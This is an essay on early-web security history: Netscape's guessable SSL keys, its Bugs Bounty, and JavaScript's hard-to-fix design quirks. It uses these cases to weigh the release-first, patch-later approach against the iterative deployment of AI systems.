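# Security flaws of the early web as evidence on releasing first and patching later

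## What release-then-patch means, and how the early web was built

Between 1994 and 1997, Netscape Communications, a Californian start-up, and its competitors released much of the technology that the commercial web still runs on. It included cookies (small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser, which sends them back with later requests), SSL (Netscape's method of encrypting web traffic) and JavaScript (the programming language of web pages). The companies worked fast and released early, and their products had security flaws. Engineers fixed some of these flaws quickly, but others remained for decades after they were publicly described.

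That history bears on the general question of whether early release reveals faults while they are still easy to fix. The question is current because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defends releasing AI systems in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, as a way to learn from each release how to make the next one safer.

### Patches and retirements

Release-then-patch means putting a technology into public use early and correcting its faults as use reveals them. The weaknesses that remain in a released system, whether or not anyone has noticed them, are its security debt. The metaphor comes from software engineering, where "technical debt" means the work programmers leave for later when they choose a quick solution. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that such debts can stay hidden until something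 fails. So the people responsible for a system may not know it has security debt, and clearing that debt usually takes more work as others build on the weak part.

Correcting a fault can mean two jobs that involve very different amounts of work and disruption. A patch removes the fault without changing behaviour that others rely on, while a retirement removes such behaviour or switches it off by default.

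An imaginary browser has two flaws. It crashes whenever a page contains a damaged image, and it lets people type passwords into pages that send them across the network unencrypted. The browser's maker can fix the crash without anyone else's help, perhaps in an afternoon, because no page depends on the crash. Refusing to send unencrypted passwords might take no more programming, but on the day of that update every site with an unencrypted login page would stop working until its owner set up encryption. Some owners would take years, and some sites have nobody maintaining them. Meanwhile, users would notice that the same pages still worked in a competing browser. Backward compatibility, the requirement that old pages, servers and programs keep working after a change, can make even a very small change take a long time.

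Early release helps with patches because more people run into the crash, and sooner. It both helps and hinders retirements, because the users and site owners who bring the fault to light also come to depend on the faulty behaviour.

### The older objection

Long before the web existed, computer security specialists had rejected the idea of adding security to a system later. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, and it paid for a panel to work out how. In the panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) explained that the designers of commercial systems had assumed any violation would be an accident, so their controls contained accidents but did little against a user who meant harm. Unless a system was designed to be secure from the start, Anderson wrote, "there is little chance that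 it can be made secure by retrofit".

The panel estimated that someone who knew an ordinary system could break into it for less than $3,000. Repairing the system's known flaws would cost about $500,000 and raise the cost of a break-in to $8,000. Rewriting selected parts, for $1.5 million to $2.5 million, would raise it to $100,000 or more, and only a complete redesign, at around $10 million, would keep the attacker out. The people who made these estimates were asking for a research budget, and the last estimate is a forecast about a kind of system that nobody had yet built. But Anderson also described a real case in which testers broke into a large operating system. Its user and its manufacturer then spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes, and a second team broke in again with less than one person-week of work.

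Anderson thought this was to be expected. Hired attackers can show that a flaw exists, but if they find nothing, that doesn't show whether the system is secure. With the techniques of the day, patching was "futile" for the Air Force, which needed a computer that would never leak secrets to a hostile programmer who was already using it. A company giving away a browser could accept much weaker security.

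Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, made the commercial version of the complaint in a 1998 article, *Testing for Security During Development: Why We Should Scrap Penetrate-and-Patch*. Penetrate-and-patch means waiting until somebody breaks a product and then issuing a fix. According to the University of Maryland's *Vulnerability Research* page, a panel at a leading security conference that year reviewed 25 years of work and concluded that penetrate-and-patch was the state of the art.

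Viega and McGraw (2001), in *Introduction to Software Security*, named four things wrong with it:

- Developers can patch only the problems they know about, and attackers do not always report what they find.
- Vendors rush patches out under market pressure, and the patches often introduce new problems.
- Patches often treat a symptom and leave the cause alone.
- Overworked administrators often do not install them.

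They added that removing bugs before release is "orders of magnitude cheaper" than removing them afterwards. Estimates of the saving vary. *Building Secure Software* (McGraw, 2002) cites figures from the contractor TRW of over $10,000 for a late fix and under $1,500 for an early one. McGraw took this to be a tenfold difference, but it is closer to seven to one. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), which applies Anderson and McGraw's argument to the release of AI systems, cites a ratio of thirty to one from the US standards institute NIST.

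Whatever the right ratio is, it applies only to faults that somebody could have found at the design stage. Greg Hoglund, who debated McGraw in the 2002 exchange, agreed that software was the root of the trouble and that companies should fix it during development. But he doubted that this could ever be enough, because no laboratory can reproduce the complexity of the real world, so some failures will appear only in use. This is the best argument for early release, and Anderson's figures don't refute it. But it doesn't establish how many of the web's faults could be found only in use, or whether anyone could still remove them cheaply once they were found.

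### Browsers, servers and standards

A browser is the program on a user's computer that fetches and displays web pages. A server is the computer, or the program on it, that sends the pages out, and a site is the collection of pages that a person or company publishes under one address. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages that lets one company's browser work with another's server. In HTTP, the web's basic protocol, the browser requests a page, the server sends back a response, and the exchange ends.

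HTTP does not carry information over from one request to the next. Tim Berners-Lee developed the web's foundations between 1989 and 1991 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020) recount in *JavaScript* that the technology circulated mostly among physicists for a couple of years. Physicists needed to fetch documents, which requires no history, and a server that keeps no record of past requests is simpler to write and can handle more readers. But this design is a problem for an online shop, because the request that puts a book in the basket and the request that pays for it reach the server as two unrelated messages, with nothing in HTTP to show that they come from one customer. Netscape's remedy was the cookie. The web also fits Anderson's complaint, since its first users had little reason to attack one another and it then went out to the general public.

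The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers, writes and publishes the rules for internet protocols, including HTTP and TLS, the standardised successor of SSL. Ecma International, a standards organisation in Switzerland, publishes the standard for JavaScript. Neither can compel a company to follow its standards, and in the 1990s both tended to publish them after the software was already in use. When the IETF published its description of HTTP 1.0 in May 1996, millions of people were already using the protocol, and the document largely recorded what existing programs did. Netscape announced in November 1996 that it would take JavaScript to Ecma. According to MacManus's *1996*, an instalment of a history of the web, Netscape had first tried the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's own standards body, which turned it down. Ecma published the first edition of the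 standard in June 1997, 21 months after JavaScript first became available to the public in a browser.

### From the first beta to the browser war

In April 1994 Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, started the company that became Netscape. His co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina, had written Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to people outside physics, at the University of Illinois. On 13 October, Andreessen's *Mosaic Netscape is out the door* (1994), a message to a mailing list of web developers, announced a beta, or test version, that anyone could download. Mosaic Communications (1994), as the company was then called, offered it free to individual, academic and research users. The press release, which The Register (2014) quotes, called it a "public beta version, enabling users to provide feedback", so release-then-patch was the stated plan from the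 first day. Version 1.0 of the browser, Netscape Navigator, followed on 15 December, and Andreessen's *fyi -- Netscape Communications ships 1.0 products* (1994) thanked the beta testers for making it possible.

Netscape released version 1.0 solely over the internet, according to EBSCO's *Release of Netscape Navigator 1.0*, which was unusual at a time when most people bought software in a box. This made new versions very cheap for the company to release, but browsers in 1995 did not update themselves. A user had to hear that a newer version existed, find it on a download server, download it and install it. In his announcement, Andreessen promoted the browser's performance on modems running at 14.4 kilobits a second, and at that speed each megabyte takes almost ten minutes. Many people reasonably kept the copy they had. A company could therefore fix a flaw and still have users running the flawed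 version a year later, and site owners had to keep serving them.

Navigator was rapidly displacing Mosaic by early 1995. Microsoft had tried to buy Netscape late in 1994, at a price that Netscape thought too low, and Netscape's managers expected a direct attack after they refused. They had ambitions of their own, too. Eich, who joined in April 1995 and created JavaScript there, starting from a ten-day prototype, recalls a rallying cry of Andreessen's: "Netscape plus Java kills Windows." (Java was a new programming language from Sun Microsystems, and Netscape was about to build it into the browser.)

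Netscape went from the first beta of its browser to the third major version in 22 months. It froze the list of features for Navigator 2.0 in August 1995 and released the first beta in September, which included JavaScript under an earlier name. Four more betas followed before the production release in March 1996. Shortly before that release, Eich told an interviewer that it would contain "numerous annoying little bugs" and that the next version would follow soon because "we move fast here". Navigator 3.0 came out in August 1996. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 3, with its own version of JavaScript, in the same month.

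Releasing first and patching later seems to have worked for ordinary bugs. MacManus quotes an October 1996 review in the trade paper *InfoWorld* that found the JavaScript in Navigator 3.0 more mature, with many of the first version's bugs gone. But by November 1996, 14 months after the first beta with JavaScript, Netscape counted more than 300,000 pages that used it. Any change to the language now had to take those pages into account.

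Competition rewarded companies for being first and being popular. Both companies gave their browsers away, and Netscape hoped to make its money from server software, so each needed as many users as it could get and new features to attract them. Viega and McGraw, who used browsers as their example of consumer software, wrote that the race for "mind share" shortened development so much that companies often scheduled no time for testing and left it to their users, which they called "just awful". Users could see a new feature at once but could hardly ever see a weakness, so a company that delayed a release to look for weaknesses put itself at a disadvantage and gained little.

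The race also encouraged imitation. Microsoft had no standard to follow, so it worked out how JavaScript behaved by studying Netscape's product. Within the language's first year, page authors were already running into differences between the two versions. A competitor that wanted existing pages to work had good reason to copy the leader's behaviour, including its mistakes. Once it had copied a mistake, both companies had to agree before either could comfortably remove it.

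### Four questions for each flaw

If releasing early keeps flaws easy to fix, then a flaw's disclosure, its repair and the end of the unsafe behaviour should happen close together. We can test this by asking four questions about any flaw of the period.

1. **When was the flaw publicly known?** The date of discovery would be more telling, but Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, observe that it is often impossible to establish, because the person who first finds a flaw may never mention it.
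2. **When did a fix exist?** A fix can be a corrected program, or a safer design that others could adopt. For some flaws it existed before the public had heard of the problem.
3. **When was the unsafe behaviour gone, or off by default?** A patch on a download server does nothing for people who have not installed it. Viega and McGraw cite data from Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh in which break-ins through a known flaw continued after the patch came out, sometimes for years.
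4. **Who had to change?** It may have been the programmers of one company, or every browser maker at once. It may also have been the owners of millions of servers and pages, many of whom had never heard of the flaw and lost nothing by leaving things as they were.

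## Netscape's guessable encryption keys of 1995

The flaw that best supports releasing first and patching later became public on 17 September 1995. Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, first-year graduate students at the University of California at Berkeley, wrote to the Cypherpunks mailing list that they could break the encryption in Netscape Navigator. The Cypherpunks were an informal group of mathematicians, computer experts and privacy advocates. Markoff (1995) reported in *Security Flaw Is Discovered In Software Used in Shopping*, a front-page story in The New York Times, that about eight million people used the browser. The bank Wells Fargo had adopted it for checking balances. Netscape released corrected versions ten days after the message.

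### Why the keys were guessable

SSL encrypts messages with a secret key, a large number that only the browser and the server should know. An eavesdropper can always try one key after another, so SSL relies on there being far too many to try. Each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key can have 2^128 values.

A large number of possible keys protects a message only if the attacker has no reason to try some before others. A lock with eight digits has 100 million settings, but if the owner sets it to a date of birth, a thief who suspects this needs only about 36,500 tries to cover a whole century. The predictable choice removes nearly all of the lock's protection, even though the lock itself is as well made as before.

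Computers are bad at choosing unpredictable numbers because they follow instructions exactly. A program that needs random numbers usually starts from a short number, the seed, and scrambles it repeatedly into a long string that looks random. The same seed always produces the same string. A dice game can safely take its seed from the clock, but with encryption, anyone who guesses the seed can calculate the key, however long it is.

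In *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* (1996), Goldberg and Wagner described how the Unix version of Navigator 1.1 made its seed from the time of day and two process numbers, which an operating system uses to keep track of running programs. An eavesdropper could work out the time to within a second from the intercepted traffic, which left a million possible microseconds. An eavesdropper who also had an account on the user's computer could look up the process numbers, leaving only about a million seeds to try. Goldberg and Wagner's workstation could try them all in about 25 seconds.

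An attacker without an account had to guess the process numbers too. Even then, the way the program mixed its ingredients left at most 47 unknown bits. At the speed of that one workstation, the searches compare as follows:

| What the attacker has to try | Number of possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Every 128-bit key | 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) | about 3 × 10^26 years |
| Every seed, without an account on the computer | at most 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | at most about 110 years |
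| Every seed, with an account | about 2^20 (about a million) | 25 seconds |

The flaw therefore shrank the search by a factor of at least 2^81, and of 2^108 for an attacker with an account. (Most people had the free version, whose keys US export rules limited to 40 bits, so for them the flaw weakened a key that was already weak.)

The 110-year figure is an upper limit. Process numbers are often small or easy to estimate, and Goldberg and Wagner expected this to let a remote attacker finish in minutes. They had less evidence for that estimate than for the 25-second figure. Three days after the disclosure, Wagner (1995) wrote in *Re: SSL implementation problem at Netscape* that they did not yet know how long the remote attack would take.

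In its first written statement, Netscape (1995) estimated that about 30 bits of the seed were unpredictable and that a break would take "a few hours". The two figures are consistent, since the students' workstation would need about seven and a half hours to try 2^30 seeds. Community ConneXion (1995), a Berkeley internet provider that campaigned for privacy, objected that Netscape had overstated the time roughly a hundredfold. The objection is fair for an attacker with an account, which is the case the students had tested.

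### Ten days from disclosure to repair

Netscape had no advance warning. Executives who followed security discussions saw the message that Sunday night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Flaws Discovered in Netscape's Browser Software* (1995). On Monday, day 1, the company told reporters that its engineers already knew how to close the hole. By day 2 it had issued the written statement, which promised to raise the unpredictable part of the seed from about 30 bits to about 300. Guessing a seed with 300 unpredictable bits would be harder than trying every 128-bit key, which is itself infeasible.

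On day 8, Netscape announced in its *Security Update news release* (1995) that the source code for the fix was on the internet for anyone to inspect and that outside experts were reviewing it. The same day, Taher Elgamal of Netscape asked other companies for help from their "best technical people" in *Random seed* (ElGamal, 1995), a message to a web security list. On day 10, Netscape released corrected beta versions of the browser for Windows, Macintosh and Unix, along with a patch for its server software, Tech Monitor reported. The final Windows version was available by the time Goldberg and Wagner wrote their article.

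Mike Homer, Netscape's vice president of marketing, told Markoff that putting software on the internet lets many more people test it, and that the company can then quickly fix the problems they report. Netscape did fix this flaw quickly, though probably in part because of the publicity. Navigator 2.0, which Netscape was about to release, contained the same flaw until the students' message prompted the company to remove it. Jeff Treuhaft, Netscape's security product manager, later told Internet Underground magazine that the company would have made the changes "eventually" anyway, but he could not say that it would have made them as soon.

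### Why the repair was quick

Netscape owned all the code that needed changing, so it did not have to persuade a competitor or a standards body. The fault was also in a part of the program that nobody outside could see. In SSL as Netscape built it, the browser chooses a secret and sends it to the server in encrypted form, and the server cannot check whether that secret is hard to guess. A corrected browser therefore worked with every existing server and page, none of which relied on Navigator's seeds being guessable.

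So this was a patch in the strict sense. Users who installed it gave up nothing and didn't have to wait for anyone else before their new keys were safe from guessing, at least on the browser's side.

The design of SSL did not have to change. On day 3, Netscape engineer Phil Karlton told the Cypherpunks in *"random" number seeds vs. Netscape* (Karlton, 1995) that the bug was mostly "a system issue" and had little to do with cryptography. A program has to collect unpredictable data from whatever its operating system offers, so Netscape needed somewhat different code for each system. A year later, Karlton reported in *Re: Mousepad RNG's?* (Karlton, 1996) that the browser now gathered enough unpredictable data at the start and kept refreshing the seed while it ran.

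The fix took a few people a modest amount of work and some lost sleep. In *Re: "random" number seeds vs. Netscape*, sameer (1995), the head of Community ConneXion, quotes Karlton's remark that fixing a bug with front-page coverage is "not nearly as much fun as it sounds". Distributing the fix over the internet also cost little. Markoff thought the real damage might be to public confidence, but investors were calm. Netscape's shares fell 75 cents on the first day, to $52.50, and *Students crack Internet shopping code* in The Independent reported that the price was apparently unaffected.

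### What the ten days leave out

A fix was available to download ten days after the public message, but users were exposed before the message and remained exposed after the fix came out.

Netscape's notes to the corrected version describe previous releases as vulnerable without exempting any, so the flaw had probably been present since version 1.0, released nine months before the disclosure. The company pointed out that nobody had reported a theft of customer information in almost a year of use by millions, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. An eavesdropper copies messages without altering them, so neither the customer nor the shop notices, and a customer who later finds a false charge on a card can't tell where the thief got the number. Nobody can say whether someone had exploited the flaw before Goldberg and Wagner found it. The patch also didn't protect old sessions, since anyone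 who had recorded them could still decrypt them.

After day 10, up to eight million people had to hear about the new version and install it. US law did not allow Netscape to offer the 128-bit version for download, so customers who had paid for the stronger encryption had to request a replacement and wait for it to arrive by post. Netscape's Commerce Server had a similar weakness when it generated its long-term keys, and installing the patch did not improve existing keys. Each company running the server also had to generate a new pair of keys and obtain a new certificate, the digital document used to verify a site's key. Until then, even visitors with a corrected browser could be at risk.

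On 11 October, Markoff (1995) reported in *Discovery of Internet Flaws Is Setback for On-Line Trade* that a criminal could intercept and alter a program during download, and that the recipient could not easily tell. Treuhaft replied that specialists had known this for a long time. He was probably right, but the flaw meant that Netscape's security fix could also be altered while users downloaded it.

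It is also doubtful that early release deserves much credit for the discovery. Users can notice a crash, but a guessable seed produces keys that look random and pages that load normally, so millions of people could use Navigator every day without learning of the flaw. Finding it required reading code that Netscape would not publish. Goldberg and Wagner had to reconstruct that code by hand from the finished software, which they called a "tedious task". After someone on the Cypherpunks list suggested looking at the random numbers, Goldberg (1995) posted a first look inside the routine, *Netscape's RNG*, on 29 August. The break followed 19 days later. Netscape's secrecy had therefore delayed two students very little, and a criminal with the same skills could have done the work without telling anyone.

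A specialist with access to the source code could have found the fault before release. Cryptographers had long known that seeds need great care, and the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* had printed an article on the subject, with working code, in November 1994, a month before Navigator 1.0. Goldberg and Wagner's article quotes Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, as saying that he had offered to review Netscape's security before the first release and that Netscape had declined. May's *Re: netscape's response* (1995) quotes a message in which Jeff Weinstein, who had since taken over Netscape's security library, admitted that he had not thought to examine the seed routine.

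So this flaw is not an example of Hoglund's claim that some failures appear only in use. Release let two capable outsiders take a copy apart, and publicity then made Netscape hurry to fix the flaw. An outside review in 1994 might have had the same result without leaving users exposed for nine months.

Netscape officials said at first that they would stop disclosing which data went into the seed, but a week later they published the code that collected it. Goldberg and Wagner welcomed this but noted that the company's other security code was still closed to outsiders.

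### The Bugs Bounty

On 10 October, 23 days after the disclosure, Netscape announced the Bugs Bounty, a programme to reward people who found faults in the beta versions of Navigator 2.0. O'Reilly's *Implementation Flaws*, part of a handbook on web security, explains the programme as a response to the public's shaken confidence. Homer said the aim was "an extensive, open review" of the new browser. Treuhaft said people were going to attack the software anyway and might do it better with a small incentive.

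A Netscape spokeswoman told Newsbytes, in *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), that the company's bug-finding contest was the first of its kind as far as it could determine. Three weeks earlier, however, Community ConneXion had announced that it would give a T-shirt to anyone who exposed flaws in supposedly secure software. Treuhaft said Netscape had been considering a bounty for a while.

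Under the rules, Netscape offered $1,000 to the first person to report a severe security bug, provided the company could reproduce it. Netscape alone decided what counted as severe, and it set no limit on the number of winners. Lesser security bugs earned an item from the company's shop, and people who found other serious bugs entered a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. In *Bugs Bounty*, a hostile commentator who signed as Alice de 'nonymous (1995) estimated that the 50 mugs together would cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares.

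The contest covered only the beta versions of 2.0, so finding a flaw in the version most people were using earned nothing. When someone asked on the list whether Goldberg and Wagner had received $25,000 for the flaw they found, Goldberg (1995) answered in *Re: PAY-OFF TIME FOR BUG-BUSTERS* that they had got only a T-shirt, from Community ConneXion.

A reward that small also depended on the finder's goodwill. In June 1997 a Danish company, Cabocomm, found a serious bug in Netscape's browser and called the reward of $1,000 and a T-shirt "insultingly low", CNNfn reported. The company wanted "reasonable compensation" for sending the details, though it would give them free to any Netscape representative who came to collect them. Bounties became common only much later. Fisher, in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, dates their real start to nine years after Netscape's contest, when Mozilla, which grew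 out of Netscape's browser, set up its own. Mozilla's *Firefox Bug Bounty Rewards* now lists more than $4 million in total payments.

According to a Wall Street Journal item circulated on the Cypherpunks list, by 11 December 1995 Netscape had paid two people $1,000 each for finding security gaps and given gifts to 50 others for finding problems unrelated to security. It had therefore learned of two serious faults for $2,000 in cash before the final release of 2.0. One prize was for a piece of JavaScript that could read a user's browsing history. The fault was in the second beta, and on 5 December Weinstein (1995), in *Re: Tricky Netscape Security Hole*, told the list that the third beta, already available, fixed it.

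## JavaScript's core rules, from ten-day prototype to standard

Netscape could close the browsing-history leak between two betas because hardly any legitimate page needed to read a visitor's history. JavaScript's rules were much harder to correct because every page with a script depended on them. Within about 18 months of the first public beta, Brendan Eich, the language's designer, could not change a rule he wanted to fix.

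### One programmer and an August deadline

The fullest account is Wirfs-Brock and Eich's history. Eich is describing his own work, and a few points rest on his memory alone, but the two relied mainly on documents from the time and are frank about the mistakes.

Eich had joined Netscape expecting to put Scheme, an existing research language, into the browser. Managers at Netscape and Sun wanted something that looked like Java and was easy enough for anyone to type a few lines into a web page. Many people at both companies doubted that a second language was needed or that Netscape had the expertise to create one. Eich wrote the prototype in ten days in May 1995 to prove it could be done. The demonstration went well and left his colleagues too optimistic about how soon they could release a more complete version.

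Because of the August feature freeze, JavaScript 1.0 consisted of whatever was working, or nearly working, three months after the prototype. Eich kept fixing bugs until the production release in March 1996. Until late that year, he was the only person working full-time on the engine, the part of the browser that runs scripts. The version in Navigator 3.0, released in August 1996, was still mostly code from the ten-day prototype.

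Eich then wanted to rewrite the engine before anyone wrote a specification, partly to correct his design mistakes before they became official. His managers wanted the specification first. He worked from home for two weeks and came back with a faster and more reliable engine. Pages depended on the results the old engine gave, including some odd ones, but not on how it worked inside, so Netscape could replace it.

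### Why "404" equals 404

JavaScript's original operator for testing whether two values are equal is `==`. Values have types, such as numbers and strings (pieces of text). The number 404 and the string "404" look alike, but a computer stores them differently, so a language needs a rule for comparing them.

Some of the trouble with JavaScript's rule came after the ten days. Netscape employees who tried early versions asked Eich to make "404" equal to 404, which is the code a web server sends when a page does not exist. They also asked for an empty string to count as 0 where a script needed a number, so that a blank field in a form would have a default value. Eich did both. In this case, early feedback added to the fault. The results were surprising:

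- `1 == '1'` is true.
- `1 == '1.0'` is true.
- `'1' == '1.0'` is false.

The first two comparisons are between a number and a string, so the browser converts the string to a number and gets 1 both times. The third is between two strings, so the browser compares them character by character and finds a difference. Two strings can therefore both equal the number 1 without equalling each other. The rule for blank fields can also cause errors, because a script that compares a customer's entry with the number 0 gets the same result whether the customer entered 0 or left the field blank.

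Some users found this confusing, and Eich decided to fix it in JavaScript 1.2, which reached beta in December 1996 and production in June 1997. In that version, values of different basic types were always unequal. The change to the engine was small, but a page that compared a form entry with a number would now always get "false", because form entries reach the script as text. Netscape hoped to protect old pages by having each script declare the version of JavaScript it was written for, but page authors were already finding those declarations hard to manage, especially if their pages also had to work in other companies' browsers.

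Meanwhile, the Ecma committee was writing the first standard. In January 1997 it had agreed to avoid changes that would force people to modify existing programs. Eich recalls that he still hoped to include his stricter `==`. Shon Katzenberger, Microsoft's main technical contributor, argued that it was too late for the change because so many existing pages would break. The standard therefore kept the conversions, and Eich restored them in JavaScript 1.3, which Netscape released in August 1998.

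In July 1997, Microsoft proposed working around the problem with a second operator, `===`, which compares two values without converting them. Internet Explorer 4 included it that October, and the committee added it to the third edition of the standard in December 1999. Adding `===` did not break existing pages, because they did not use it.

Users had therefore noticed the fault by late 1996, and a fix was in public beta by that December. But the old behaviour remains, because removing it would have required work from the owners of all the pages that relied on it.

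### How accidents became rules

Microsoft started work on its own version of JavaScript in October 1995, while Netscape's was still in beta. To copy Netscape's behaviour without a specification, Katzenberger and others ran test versions of Internet Explorer 3 on thousands of sites that used JavaScript and compared the results with Netscape's. Whenever the results differed, Katzenberger had to work out what Netscape's browser was doing.

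This method cannot distinguish a deliberate decision from an accident. One difference concerned frames, regions of a page that each hold a separate document. Microsoft had isolated each frame's scripts from the others. Its engineers were shocked to discover that Netscape's browser let scripts in different frames freely exchange objects, which are bundles of data and functions. Microsoft did a good deal of re-engineering to allow this too, although isolation looks like the safer starting point.

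The committee settled many details in a similar way. Guy Steele of Sun, who edited the first standard, would ask what should happen in some unusual case. If Eich and Katzenberger were unsure or disagreed, each tried it in his own company's browser, and if the results matched, that became the rule. Since Microsoft had copied Netscape, a match was only weak evidence that anyone had thought about the case. The method was still reasonable, because the committee had given itself about seven months from its first meeting to approval, and browser makers would probably have ignored a standard that contradicted both leading browsers.

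Even a finished text could be changed if it broke existing pages. In late 1999, after the committee had accepted the third edition, Microsoft changed one of its text-handling functions to match the final draft. A number of sites, including microsoft.com, stopped working properly, so the committee changed the draft.

A workaround from 1995 took much longer to become standard. Many people then still used Mosaic or Navigator 1, which displayed a script's code as text on the page. Page authors could hide the code by wrapping it in HTML's comment marks, which tell a browser not to display the text between them. But those marks were not valid JavaScript, so newer browsers would have failed to run the script. Eich therefore made JavaScript treat the opening mark as the start of a one-line comment. Netscape never documented this as official syntax, but page authors used it, other browser makers supported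 it, and the committee added it to the standard in 2015.

### The wrong answer for null

JavaScript 1.1 added `typeof`, an operator that reports a value's type. For `null`, the value that means "no object", it returns "object". Eich recalls that this was unintentional. His engine marked each value's type with an internal tag, and `null` had the same tag as objects.

Programmers mostly use `typeof` to check whether a value is an object before reading from it. `null` passes this check, and reading from it then causes an error.

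By 2008, Douglas Crockford, a committee member and influential teacher of JavaScript, thought it was "too late to fix typeof". Michaux quotes his comment in *typeof null, and criticism of idiots who wrote isNull*. Programmers had already written functions to detect `null`, and Crockford expected the change to break code of that kind.

The committee nevertheless considered a correction for its next major edition. In a reply to Horwat's *Jan 19 meeting notes* (2011), Eich argued that it could make only a handful of breaking changes, because each one made moving to the new version harder. He counted the change to `typeof` among them, and called it awkward because programmers would have to test their running code or use a special analysis tool to find the places it affected. In *typeof null*, a discussion on the committee's mailing list, he explained that the new answer would apply only to scripts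 that opted in to the new edition.

Browser developers tested the proposed correction to `typeof null`. At Google, rossberg added it as an optional setting in *Implement Harmony semantics for typeof null (behind a flag)* so that the company could test it on the actual web, and warned that it might break existing programs. At Mozilla, evilpies submitted a trial patch in *implementing typeof null proposal*. The first reply quoted *Star Wars*: "Good luck. You're gonna need it." Mozilla closed the request without adopting the patch. The committee rejected the change, and a later discussion, *Inconsistency with null*, attributes the rejection to the risk of breaking the web.

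### Which faults matter for security

The faults described so far are mainly nuisances. A careless comparison can make a site insecure if a script uses it to check permissions, but the weakness is then in that site's own code, and its owner can fix it. Two other features of the language matter more, because they let outsiders' text or code interfere with a page.

JavaScript's `eval` function takes a string and runs it as a program. Eich put it into the ten-day prototype after informal talks with Andreessen and a few early engineers, on the intuition that some applications would need to turn text into programs while they ran. It becomes dangerous when part of the string comes from someone else, because text meant as data can then run as code.

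That risk grew when programmers found a new use for `eval`. In the early 2000s Crockford popularised JSON, a data exchange format written in a subset of JavaScript. A script could pass JSON text to `eval` and get usable objects back in one step. But if an attacker slipped commands into the text, the browser would run them. The fifth edition of the standard, in 2009, added a JSON reader that does not run what it reads. `eval` is still in the language, and only programs that switched to the new reader became safer.

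The other weakness is that scripts can change objects they share. Objects in JavaScript inherit behaviour from another object, called their prototype. Changing a prototype affects every object that inherits from it, including objects that already exist. A script can also replace most of the language's built-in functions. Such changes are useful when one author controls the whole page, and libraries came to rely on them to supply features that older browsers lacked.

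Navigator 3.0 let a page load scripts from several web servers. These scripts normally ran in one environment and shared the same built-in objects, so an advertiser's script could replace a function that the page's login code depended on. Wirfs-Brock and Eich write that web developers eventually realised that such scripts could steal passwords or change a page to trick its users. By 2007, 11 years after Navigator 3.0, advertising brokers were unknowingly distributing malicious ads. By then, banning scripts from other servers would have hurt the advertising that paid for much of the web.

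### What strict mode could change

The fifth edition also introduced strict mode, a version of JavaScript with some of the worst features removed. A programmer turns it on with a short line at the start of a script or function. Older browsers treat that line as a piece of text that does nothing. The designers made strict mode only remove features, so that a working strict script would also run in browsers without strict mode. Otherwise, programmers would have avoided it until nearly all their visitors had new browsers.

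Some of strict mode's restrictions catch ordinary errors. If a programmer misspells a variable's name while assigning a value to it, old JavaScript silently creates a new variable, whereas strict mode reports an error. Others help with security. `eval` can no longer add variables to the code around it, and functions no longer automatically receive access to the global object, through which a script can reach the whole page.

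The restriction on the global object allowed better sandboxes, which are restricted environments for code that a site does not trust. Before 2009, any function could reach the global object even if the sandbox tried to hide it. A sandbox that accepts only strict code can prevent this. The same edition let scripts freeze objects, so a site could lock its shared objects before giving other people's code access to them.

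All of these additions are optional. A site that writes its own scripts in strict mode is still exposed to an advertiser's script that changes the built-in objects, unless the site has frozen them or confined the advertiser's script to a sandbox. Security weaknesses are therefore harder to fix by adding features than nuisances are. A programmer who switches to `===` gets the whole benefit immediately, while a site owner has to control what everyone else's code on the page can do.

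Strict mode also could not correct `typeof null`, because the same script would then have behaved differently in new and old browsers. The same reasoning rules out repairing `==`. Crockford had proposed a separate, secure dialect of JavaScript that would not have to work with old pages. A working group met four times in 2008 and 2009 to explore the idea. The committee then abandoned it, although some of the group's ideas influenced later editions.

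In one case the committee changed the rules for old pages as well. While it was preparing the fifth edition, attackers were exploiting a loophole that let one script intercept values as another script stored them in new objects. Closing it meant changing how all scripts created objects. Wirfs-Brock and Eich describe this as the kind of breaking change that browser makers will accept to fix a security vulnerability. The change was probably easier to accept because few legitimate pages can have needed the loophole.

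### Improvement by addition

The best defence of Netscape's haste is that JavaScript succeeded. It was small, and beginners could use it without learning much, which was the purpose of the automatic conversions. It was also available early. In December 1995, the same week that Netscape and Sun announced JavaScript, Microsoft said it wanted a form of Visual Basic to become the standard for programming web pages. If Netscape had spent another year on a cleaner design, Microsoft's language might have become the standard instead.

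Nobody can test that claim. Wirfs-Brock and Eich themselves accept that another language could have filled the role, so Netscape's need for speed is clearer than the web's. The deadline also does not excuse every fault, since Eich could have refused to make "404" equal 404 without delaying the release.

A stronger point in JavaScript's favour is how much better it became. Two attempts at a far-reaching redesign, one from 1999 to 2003 and the other from 2005 to 2008, ended without a standard. The committee made progress when it left the old features alone and put better ones beside them:

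| Original feature | Problem | Later addition | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| `==` | Converts values before comparing them | `===` | 1999 |
| `eval`, used to read data | Can run commands hidden in the data | A dedicated JSON reader | 2009 |
| Ordinary functions | Can always reach the global object | Strict mode | 2009 |
| `var`, which creates a variable | The variable is visible in more of the program than many programmers expect | `let` and `const` | 2015 |

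Every feature in the first column still works. In 1999 the committee moved several obsolete features into an appendix, hoping that browser makers would eventually drop them. Wirfs-Brock and Eich call this hope naïve. The standard grew from 95 pages in 1997 to 545 in 2015. Programmers had to learn which parts of the language to avoid, and Crockford wrote a best-selling book on the subject and a tool that checks scripts for dubious constructions.

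Even a rarely used behaviour could hold up a change. The 1999 standard had deliberately excluded functions declared inside certain blocks of code, but browser makers supported them anyway, each differently. When the committee set out to define them, an agenda published by Ecma International (2013) included the question of whether to break the existing usage and contact the roughly 20 sites known to rely on it.

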